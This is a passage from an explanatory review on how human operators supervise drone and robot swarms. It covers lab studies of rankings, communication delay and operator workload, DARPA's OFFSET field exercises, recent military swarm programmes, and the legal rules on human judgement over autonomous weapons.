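The experiment also shows why displaying uncertainty doesn't always help. It deliberately included some alerts where the software was confident but wrong and others where it was hesitant but right, so participants could not rely on its confidence to judge whether it was correct. A swarm's ranking could mislead operators in a similar way if it based confidence only on the number of reports. Fifty drones could agree closely on a target's value because their sensors all had the same fault.

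Other recent work with language models mostly covers different parts of the operator's job. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports missions 64.2% shorter than with manual coding, but this measures how quickly people can command drones, not how well they choose from a ranking. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) found lower perceived workload with AI support and an average trust rating of 4.64, with most answers between 4 and 5, though high trust is good only if the advice is reliable. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns a one-sentence request into a mission for several drones and was tested in 255 simulated missions without human participants.

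No published experiment appears to have given operators of hub-based swarms a full ranked list of targets or pairings. Rovira and colleagues tested full rankings and deliberately wrong advice, but their task had no swarms that kept deciding while the operator read the list. Barr and colleagues tested ranked advice with several drones, but the software ranked actions and the drones did not choose targets collectively. A direct test would give operators in the four-swarm task an unranked list, a ranking of targets, or a ranking of pairings by group total, with some rankings deliberately wrong. It would score the total value of the allocation and compare operators with a program that always follows the ranking, to show whether they improve on it.

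## What happens when information and commands arrive late?

A ranking can include only targets that drones have already reported, and its numbers may be out of date by the time the operator reads them. Three things can make an operator's information or commands late:

- Late discovery: a target is missing from the display until a drone has found it and flown back to the hub.
- Communication delay: reports and commands take time to travel between the swarm and the operator.
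- Settling time: after a command arrives, the drones still have to fly, meet and recruit one another before the swarm's behaviour changes.

The corrected algorithm's interaction delay differs from the others because its designers added it on purpose to help the swarm choose better.

### One distant target, from discovery to response

Suppose a swarm's best target, worth 1.0, lies 350 m from the hub, and another worth 0.9 lies at 150 m. Drones will probably find the near one first. At 60 km/h, a drone needs at least 21 seconds to fly back from the far target, compared with 9 seconds from the near one, and the target's value stays hidden until a second supporter has returned.

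The map doesn't show when a target is missing. Each hub in the laboratory task started with four targets around it, so an operator who noticed the pattern could wait for the fourth to appear. In a real search, nobody would know how many to expect.

An operator can easily commit too soon here, because the near target may reach the 30% support that the *decide* command requires while the far one is still undiscovered or has no value. Once the operator sends the command, the swarm converts so quickly that there is little time to reconsider.

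The first value to appear can also mislead. If the 10% error is again taken as a standard deviation, the average of two reports on the far target will be lower than the average of 20 reports on the near one about 9% of the time. More reports would correct this, but a drone needs 42 seconds to visit the far target and return with another report.

Even an operator who recognises the better target has to wait for the swarm to respond. The *investigate* command reaches only drones inside the hub, and uncommitted drones spend about nine tenths of their time outside it. If half of the swarm's 200 drones are uncommitted, only about ten are in the hub at any moment, which is just enough for one command. Those ten must fly to the target and back before they can recruit others. An operator who checks after 20 seconds will see hardly any further growth in support, even though the command is working.

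An *abandon* command also takes effect gradually, because supporters that are away from the hub receive it only when they return. The interface that Cody and colleagues built gave operators less feedback about this command than about *investigate*. A green circle beside an *investigate* command turned red once ten drones had acknowledged it, but the circle beside an *abandon* command stayed green, even if a moving hub had left behind stray drones that never received the command. A display that separated supporters in the hub from those that had not been in contact recently would help operators tell a slow response from a failed one.

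In this task, the link between the hub and the operator's screen appears to have been instant. Cody and colleagues expect real teams to have communication problems that make a swarm harder to observe and influence. Operators typically sent the *decide* command about 35 seconds after support reached 30%. If information and commands each took 10 seconds to travel, the same operators' command would reach the hub after about 55 seconds. An operator trying to stop a bad choice would face the same 20-second delay, and the swarm might already have committed.

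### Predicting where robots will be in 20 seconds

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested a delay of this length in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Each of 21 participants guided 40 simulated robots around a 100 m square field containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots within 4 m detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together.

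Participants steered by giving the whole swarm a heading. Each robot received the heading with a random error, often tens of degrees, then repeatedly adjusted its direction to match the average of its neighbours. Robots that stayed connected eventually moved in the same direction. Participants could also command the robots to keep a suitable distance from one another, but if they did so too early, the resulting movement could disrupt the robots' shared heading.

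Everyone did the task three times, in random order: without a delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a predictive display. When there was a delay, the map was 10 seconds old and a new command took another 10 seconds to reach the robots. The predictive display predicted where each robot would be 20 seconds after the moment shown on the map, when a command sent now would reach it. The software did this by extending each robot's current movement in a straight line. If a command was already on its way, the prediction stopped at the point where the robots would receive it.

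| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of the richest region (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands issued | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Delay significantly reduced the number of targets found (p = 0.021) and the coverage (p = 0.007). When the display showed the prediction, neither measure differed significantly from its value without delay. Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the problem, and Roundtree and colleagues later described its users as performing as well as people who had no delay.

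The averages suggest that the prediction restored about two thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage. The paper doesn't directly compare the two delayed conditions, which would show whether the display helped. Based on the reported p-values, that comparison would probably give a p-value between 0.10 and 0.15 for each measure. The display probably helped, but a study of 21 people can't show that it cancelled the effect of the delay.

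Straight-line prediction also suited these robots unusually well because they moved at 0.5 m/s and covered only 10 m in 20 seconds. A drone flying at 60 km/h would cover 333 m in that time, and might reach a target and turn back. An operator choosing a target also needs a forecast of support more than a forecast of each drone's position. A comparable aid would therefore show the support each target is likely to have when a new command arrives.

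### When waiting improves the result

An operator may need to let a swarm stabilise before giving it another command, because a new command may interrupt its response to the last one. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for this idea in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. It differs from the usual assumption that a robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it.

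The evidence came from the same kind of target search. Participants with a delay issued fewer commands, and their swarms were better connected. Connectivity here is zero when the swarm has split into separate groups and rises as the links between robots become denser. Each new heading brought back the robots' individual errors, so frequent commands gave them less time to agree.

But the participants who waited longer because of the delay also found fewer targets. The experiment shows that waiting helped keep the swarm together, not that it improved the search. Participants who used the spacing command least covered less ground, and those who used it most had larger heading errors, but the groups found similar numbers of targets.

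Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, gave the idea a formal definition and a method for calculating the best time to send a command. For a swarm that has to reach a new goal as soon as possible, the definition can be written as

$$w + R(x_w) < R(x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is the swarm's present state, $x_w$ is its state after waiting $w$ seconds, and $R(x)$ is the time it needs to reach the new goal if it receives the command in state $x$. Waiting helps if the total time, including the wait, is shorter than the time after an immediate command.

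This can happen even with a single robot. Suppose the robot slows as it approaches its goal, so that its speed in metres per second is always a tenth of the remaining distance in metres. It starts at 0 m and is heading for 10 m when the operator decides that it should stop at 6 m. It counts as arrived once it is within 10 cm of its goal.

| Operator sends the new goal after | Robot arrives after |
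|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 9 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 53 seconds |

A robot heading for 10 m passes 6 m quickly, but if the operator redirects it to 6 m at once, it slows down long before it gets there. Waiting before redirecting it can therefore help, but waiting too long is worse than not waiting, because the robot overshoots and has to come back. Waiting would not help at all if the new goal lay in the opposite direction.

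*Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) reports a proof that every stable linear system with fixed rules has some states in which waiting helps, though waiting is not always better. In one example, when a swarm received a command immediately, it split up and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them arrived when the command came later. In another, the best time to send the command was 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds was too early.

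People can learn to judge this timing to some extent. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that participants learned to approximate the best moment to switch a swarm from one formation to another, and that displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement could improve the participants' performance. Li, Nam and colleagues, in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, report that people in this earlier work almost always acted too early.

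Li and colleagues tested a planning aid with 21 people who guided ten simulated robots past obstacles. Participants chose how long each behaviour should last, and the aid could then choose the best sequence of behaviours. The 11 people with the aid used it for only about a quarter of their plans, and their paths were not significantly shorter than those of the other ten. Because participants still set the durations, the aid gave little help with timing, the part people had found difficult before.

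The swarms in these experiments were moving, changing formation or following a planned route, not choosing among targets. In the four-swarm task with the original algorithm, operators who issued more commands had more success in hard decisions, because a swarm left alone tended to settle on a poor target nearby. This gives some reason for caution about applying the experiments' results to target selection. Waiting makes sense while useful reports are still coming in or a previous command is taking effect, but it is risky when a bad target is steadily gaining support.

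Late messages within the swarm can also change its final choice. According to a thesis summary from Carnegie Mellon University, an adversary could shift the point on which an entire swarm agreed just by changing when some members updated. A supervisor would therefore need to know whether messages were reaching all parts of the swarm on time.

### Waiting for a busy operator

Commands can arrive late even over an instant link, because the operator may be dealing with another swarm. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) divides the time a vehicle waits for its operator into three parts. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to work out a solution and send it. Queueing time is how long the vehicle waits while the operator finishes helping another one. Unnoticed time is how long the operator takes to realise that the vehicle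 needs help.

They measured these times with 12 people, most of them officer trainees or serving military personnel. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Interaction time averaged 81.5 seconds, queueing time 35.0 and unnoticed time 263.7. It's unclear from the paper whether these are averages per event or totals for a session, so the proportions are more useful than the seconds. Unnoticed time made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

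The usual fan-out formula leaves out both queueing and unnoticed time. Cummings and Mitchell added them as wait time ($WT$):

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

When neglect time ($NT$) is 60 seconds and interaction time ($IT$) is 20 seconds, a 15-second wait, either in a queue or before the operator notices, lowers fan-out from 4 to 2.7. In the experiment, including these waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator.

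The drop was smallest with the most automated version, in which the software acted unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. People using this version still overlooked problems. Those who received recommendations for avoiding future busy periods had particular trouble because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of what was happening now.

Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The measure of unnoticed time counted any period in which an aircraft needed help and the operator was inactive, so it may have included time the operator spent thinking about the problem. Each operator supervised four aircraft, and the waits would probably be shorter with two.

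If information or commands arrive late, the operator can lose the chance to intervene before a swarm commits to a target. Suppose three swarms start to favour poor targets at the same moment and will each commit in 40 seconds. The operator needs 15 seconds per swarm. Without delays, the commands arrive after 15, 30 and 45 seconds, in time for two of the swarms. If information and commands each take 10 seconds to arrive, the commands reach the swarms after 35, 50 and 65 seconds, in time for only one.

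The order in which the operator helps swarms can matter too. Sycara describes two search-and-rescue experiments in which operators also had to repair faulty robots. When all the faults were similar, an alarm panel listing every faulty robot worked better than software that sent the operator to the robot that had waited longest. When repair times varied, sending operators to the quickest repair first did about as well as the best alternative on every measure. Swarms would need a different rule, since the most urgent case is usually the swarm closest to committing to a bad target.

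Switching between swarms also takes time. Hussein and Abbass cite evidence that people can need a long time to regain their awareness of a task after an interruption. Cummings and Mitchell counted this time as part of interaction time because they could not measure it separately. Operators can also shorten queues by sharing the work. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) applies the mathematics of queues to teams of remote pilots who jointly manage multiple aircraft.

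Alerts could directly reduce the time that a problem goes unnoticed. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes software that uses compact messages from autonomous vehicles to identify which vehicles are likely to need a remote operator. A similar system for swarms could warn the operator that a poor target is gaining support before the swarm is close to committing to it.

### When the link comes and goes

*MoRoCo* (2025) notes that many methods for supervising robots assume a reliable connection. It proposes letting a fleet switch between ways of communicating, for example by keeping a continuous link for one request and making only occasional contact for another.

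*FlyKites* (2025) shows how out of date an operator's picture can become. In its simulations, eight ground robots explored a cave and a large building. They could communicate only within 5 m and in direct line of sight, and the system aimed to update the operator every 60 seconds. A robot moving at its top speed of 0.6 m/s could travel 36 m between updates, more than half the width of either map.

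Updates that far apart would be a serious problem in the four-swarm task, where decisions took about four minutes with the corrected algorithm. A target could pass 30% support just after one update and win the swarm's commitment before the next. The display would need to show the age of each hub's information, since an unchanged icon could mean that nothing had happened or that no report had arrived. Any veto period would also have to allow for communication delay. With a 10-second delay each way, a 30-second veto period would leave the operator only 10 seconds to notice the proposal, judge it and respond.

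*HECTOR* (2026) reduces the traffic by having robots report to team leaders, so the operator doesn't receive every detail. The operator can cancel tasks or reassign robots during a mission, but the system lets any action that can't be interrupted continue, even if the operator responded quickly to the display and the cancellation arrived just after the action began.

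## Do the laboratory findings apply to military swarms?

In the four-swarm experiments, nobody jammed the swarms or tried to deceive them, and no target was a person. The closest field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. From 2017 to 2021, teams led by the contractors Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each built a swarm of small drones and ground robots and tested it in mock towns where US soldiers train for urban combat.

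### One commander and about a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies the Raytheon team at the last of six field exercises, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

Two people took turns as "swarm commander". Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. A year at that rate is about 150 to 400 hours of practice, while the volunteers in the four-swarm task got five minutes before each trial. The commander worked indoors, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a 3D model of the town, and could not see the real robots.

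The figure of 100 includes virtual robots, which existed only in software but took commands in the same way as physical ones. On 16 November, when DARPA brought visitors, one commander had 91 physical robots available and used 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 virtual robots, and the commander's count reached 103. That count includes every robot used at any point, so fewer were active at once. The drones had to return for new batteries every 10 to 20 minutes. The team set out 140 physical robots for its final session, but two commanders shared them.

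The Northrop Grumman team's paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, reports a higher number from the same exercise, with one user controlling 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. An earlier project cited in the paper needed two people for 50 drones.

### How often was the commander overloaded?

Adams and her co-authors estimated workload from sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Neural networks turned these readings into separate estimates of mental, physical, speech and listening workload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took visual workload from an older model's average. They combined the estimates every five seconds into an overall score from 0 to 100 and counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

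The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%), or about half an hour of the 17 hours of usable data. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

The low average partly reflects long quiet periods, including time spent waiting for the network to restart. In the 35 minutes when the visitors watched and the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5% in the rest of that session. The longest overload came the next day, when the commander was trying to send commands through a failing network. It lasted about as long as a swarm took to make a decision in the four-swarm task, so an operator overloaded for that long could miss an entire decision.

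The estimates are rough. The neural networks were trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. The noise meter malfunctioned in every session, so the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. Fixing visual workload at an average was a more serious problem because following robots on a virtual map is mostly visual work. A commander who was struggling to keep track of them would not have received a higher workload score. Stress, however, raised the commanders' heart rates, which made the software overestimate their physical effort.

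Part of the difficulty was picking individual robots for a task, which both commanders found tedious. In some sessions, the software assigned real and virtual robots interchangeably, so one commander had to select virtual drones by hand because launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. At another point, the team was "flying blind," as the commander put it, because position reports had fallen at least half a minute behind, but it kept issuing commands.

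In the Oregon State University podcast interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said that a commander's workload rose while they prepared a command and dropped once they had sent it. Launching a prepared plan hardly changed their workload. This agrees with the laboratory evidence that an operator's effort depends more on the number of commands than on the number of drones, but it is weak support because the exercise did not compare larger and smaller swarms under similar conditions.

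Adams and colleagues also report that the commanders completed their missions, but the study did not measure how well they chose each target. It therefore shows that one trained person can keep a large group of robots working, but not whether that person would notice if the robots were going to the wrong place.

### Who chose the targets?

In the laboratory task, the swarm chose a target and the operator could influence the choice, whereas in OFFSET people named a place and a task, and software chose the robots. The Raytheon team's software selected nearby robots with suitable equipment. The Northrop Grumman team's software held a kind of auction, in which each robot bid based on its distance from the job, its battery and its condition, and a central program assigned the work.

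The robots in these systems did not campaign for rival targets, so environmental bias and interaction delay have no direct equivalent. The Northrop Grumman team says its system is more accurately called a "multi-robot system" than a swarm. The laboratory findings about attention, late information and the drawbacks of repeated commands therefore transfer more easily than those about best-of-n decisions.

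People made many of the important choices before a mission began. A typical plan had three phases: gathering information, locating a high-value target and securing it. The commander started each phase but had no practical way to rewrite the plan in the headset, and so handled surprises by issuing extra commands. One commander found that the plans added little workload but felt very anxious at the start, because triggering the wrong phase could have serious consequences.

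The commander also often carried out a team leader's decisions about which plans and tasks to run. Both commanders found that talking to colleagues added to their workload, and one singled out a colleague who kept switching between asking for information and asking for new tasks.

The Northrop Grumman team gave these jobs to different people, based on how much responsibility one person could handle without being overloaded:

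- The commander sets the objectives and adapts the plan, but does not directly command the swarm.
- The operator turns the plan into commands, reports what the swarm finds and recommends changes.
- The health engineer monitors the network and diagnoses faults in individual robots.

A field operations officer and support crew launched, recovered and repaired the robots, so the one user controlling 174 robots was part of a larger team. In the four-swarm task, a single volunteer launched and recovered the robots, and none of the simulated robots needed repair.

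Sharing a job between two people may not halve the work. When the two Raytheon commanders split the town between them in the final session, one felt that the workload had gone down, but the other felt that it had gone up because they had to talk more and work out whose commands had caused what near the boundary between their areas.

The Northrop Grumman operator gave commands by drawing on a map. Software recognised each symbol and passed it to the program that assigned the robots, so one sketch could direct many of them. The software was 95% accurate with two examples of each symbol and could improve with more. During one busy minute of the visitors' session, the Raytheon commander issued fourteen commands. At a 5% error rate, the software would have a 51% chance of misreading at least one of fourteen drawn commands. The interface would need to show the operator which symbols the software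 had recognised before the robots acted.

### What have armed forces shown since?

The US military now wants operators to give such commands in ordinary language. In January 2026, it opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into tasks for a mixed fleet. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said operators should be able to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". He called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. The announcement does not specify when the operator would approve a target.

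The department announced progress on 19 November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026), but will not publish results until the challenge ends. The programme has strong institutional backing. In September, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set up a command to bring military drone operations together. None of this yet shows how well an operator can supervise the software.

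A live test offers firmer evidence that one person can direct several armed drones. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), a Polish technology report, describes a US range test in which one soldier supervised three small drones as they struck three targets with live munitions. The soldier gave general commands, and software from Auterion coordinated the attacks according to set priorities. It is unclear from the report whether the soldier picked the targets, approved targets the software proposed, or only set the priorities.

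Most other details come from the maker. According to Chip.pl, Auterion's drones were already carrying out AI-assisted attacks in Ukraine every day, and the company expected its swarm software to enter combat there within months. An AI-assisted attack by one drone differs from a swarm dividing targets among its members. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* described military swarming as largely unproven in combat and noted that the drones in light shows follow programmed routes. Scout AI, a US company, makes similar claims for a product that assigns ground vehicles and drones by spoken command. Its chief executive told NextGen Defense that the product "keeps the human at the center", a description too vague to show how the operator and the software divide the work.

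The table compares what people and software decide in these systems.

| System | What a person specifies | What the software or swarm chooses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-swarm task | Optional influence over each choice | The target, unless the operator intervenes | Experiments with volunteers |
| OFFSET | Places and tasks, in advance or during the mission | Which robots go | Field exercises with mock targets |
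| Three-drone test | General commands and priorities | How to coordinate the attacks, and possibly which targets to attack | One live test, with few public details |
| Orchestrator challenge | Effects, limits, timing and priorities | Tasks for each vehicle, and possibly targets | Results not yet public |

The uncertainty in the last two rows matters a great deal because "one operator commanding a swarm" could mean that either the soldier or the software picks the individual targets. A soldier who points to three vehicles has selected three targets. If the soldier tells the drones to attack vehicles in an area, largest first, the soldier has selected a category and the software picks the individual targets.

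### From sites to people and objects

The laboratory task and OFFSET both made identification easy. In the laboratory task, each site has a true value, which visiting drones measure with a known error. In OFFSET, printed tags similar to QR codes stood in for hostile fighters, non-combatants, explosives and high-value targets, and a robot read the tag and looked up its meaning. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects could make more mistakes and increase the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because image quality was poor and robots often lost contact.

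Even accurate recognition software can produce many false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose a swarm inspects 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military and the rest civilian. If its software recognises 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military, it will flag 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. The operator would then have to reject about half of the targets the swarm proposed, whereas in the laboratory every target on the map was a valid destination.

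Deception makes this worse because a convincing decoy, like a shared sensor fault, can mislead every drone in the same way, so more reports won't correct the error. None of the displays in the earlier experiments had to distinguish a well-measured target from a convincing decoy.

The value of a target would also be harder to define in military use. Roundtree and colleagues gave their volunteers the single aim of getting the highest score, but two officers might reasonably disagree about whether a radio mast matters more than a vehicle, and the answer could change within minutes.

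Jamming affects both the robots and the operator. Another Polish report, Spider's Web's *Rój dronów ma myśleć. Nie trzeba będzie sterować każdym dronem z osobna* (2026), cites jammed satellite navigation, attacks on radio links, imitated signals and attempts to destroy control stations as reasons for DARPA's new work on robot teams that can reorganise themselves without instructions from a central command. According to Chip.pl, Auterion's drones keep pursuing their assigned tasks if they lose contact completely. The company presents this as resilience, but it also means that a drone may complete a task after the operator has tried to cancel it, because a late cancellation may never arrive.

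OFFSET had serious communication problems even without enemy jamming. Buildings blocked signals, and on 17 November network faults kept physical robots from flying for most of a two-hour session. The team also worked in cold weather for an average of 13.5 hours a day, and the commanders warmed their hand controllers inside their clothes to keep them responsive. Laboratory results from alert volunteers in 20-minute trials may overestimate how well a crew would perform in these conditions, although training should improve the crew's performance. OFFSET can't show which effect is larger for ordinary soldiers, because it had only two commanders and both had built the system.

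### What do the rules require?

Attacking a target of high military value can still be unlawful. Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. In the weighted score from the ranking example, a high value could make up for a poor rating on another quality. Civilian status can't be traded off this way, because attacking civilians who are taking no part in the fighting is unlawful whatever the score.

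Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), when attackers can choose among several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose that A and B in the two-hub example were military objectives worth 100 and 95, and that civilians were close to A. If those values count as similar, the rule favors B, but the laboratory's measure would count that choice as an error.

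The same article requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The *abandon* command is a rough equivalent, but it took effect only as drones returned to the hub. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

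The US Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

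The same three drones could therefore fall into either class, depending on the command they received. The attack would be semi-autonomous if the operator pointed to three vehicles, but could be autonomous if the software chose them. The class matters because the 2023 version requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The directive also requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Laboratory methods could help to test this. Operators answered probe questions far more accurately with the hub-centred display than with the individual-drone display, so a claim that an interface is understandable needs to be supported by measurements from people doing the task. The directive also requires engagements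 to stay within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. If a system can't do that, it must stop or request further input, and it can only request input over a working link.

In international talks, states have not relied on a single definition of adequate control. In 2019, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty, endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. In 2023, they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons by consensus and to report to a review conference in 2026. The group's 2025 working text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording would allow different arrangements for a missile defence system at sea and a drone swarm in a town, but it does not specify how much time or information an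 operator needs.

### When is one person's supervision meaningful?

One argument that people can meaningfully supervise a swarm is that they can make the decision that matters without controlling every drone. A commander can choose particular targets in advance, with advisers and time to check, and leave the flying to software. OFFSET's commanders handled this kind of work with only short periods of overload. The laboratory experiments also show that people can correct a swarm where it is weakest. A swarm can also have a simple way to stop, such as the Northrop Grumman team's separate emergency channel, which let the operator make every drone land and disarm.

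The same evidence also supports a more pessimistic reading. With the original algorithm, laboratory operators got 44% of hard decisions wrong, even though the screen showed them the value of each discovered target. A plan approved hours earlier may no longer be suitable if civilians have moved. Research on automation bias suggests that approval can become a habit under time pressure, especially if the software is usually right.

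Whether the laboratory findings apply depends largely on how quickly proposals reach the operator. Suppose 100 drones search for ten minutes and one in ten finds a possible target. The operator then has about a minute for each proposal, roughly the pace of the four-swarm task. If the same 100 drones all report a possible target within one minute, the operator has 0.6 seconds for each, which is too little time to check them individually. The operator would have to hold most of them back or approve them as a group.

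The ratio of robots to operators is a poor measure of control, because an operator with three fast drones and no time to refuse may have less influence than one with 100 drones that wait for approval. But targets can move while the drones wait, and a hovering drone is easier to shoot down, so commanders will be under pressure to let the software proceed without approval. That pressure is strongest when communications are jammed and the fighting moves quickly, which is also when the swarm's decisions are least reliable.

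Armed forces could test how well operators supervise a swarm in an exercise with realistic delays and workload. The organisers could include decoys and civilian objects among the targets the swarm proposes, count how many of those proposals the operator stops in time, and compare the result with the same swarm running without an operator. OFFSET had most of what such a test needs, including tags that stood for non-combatants, but Adams and colleagues set out to measure workload.
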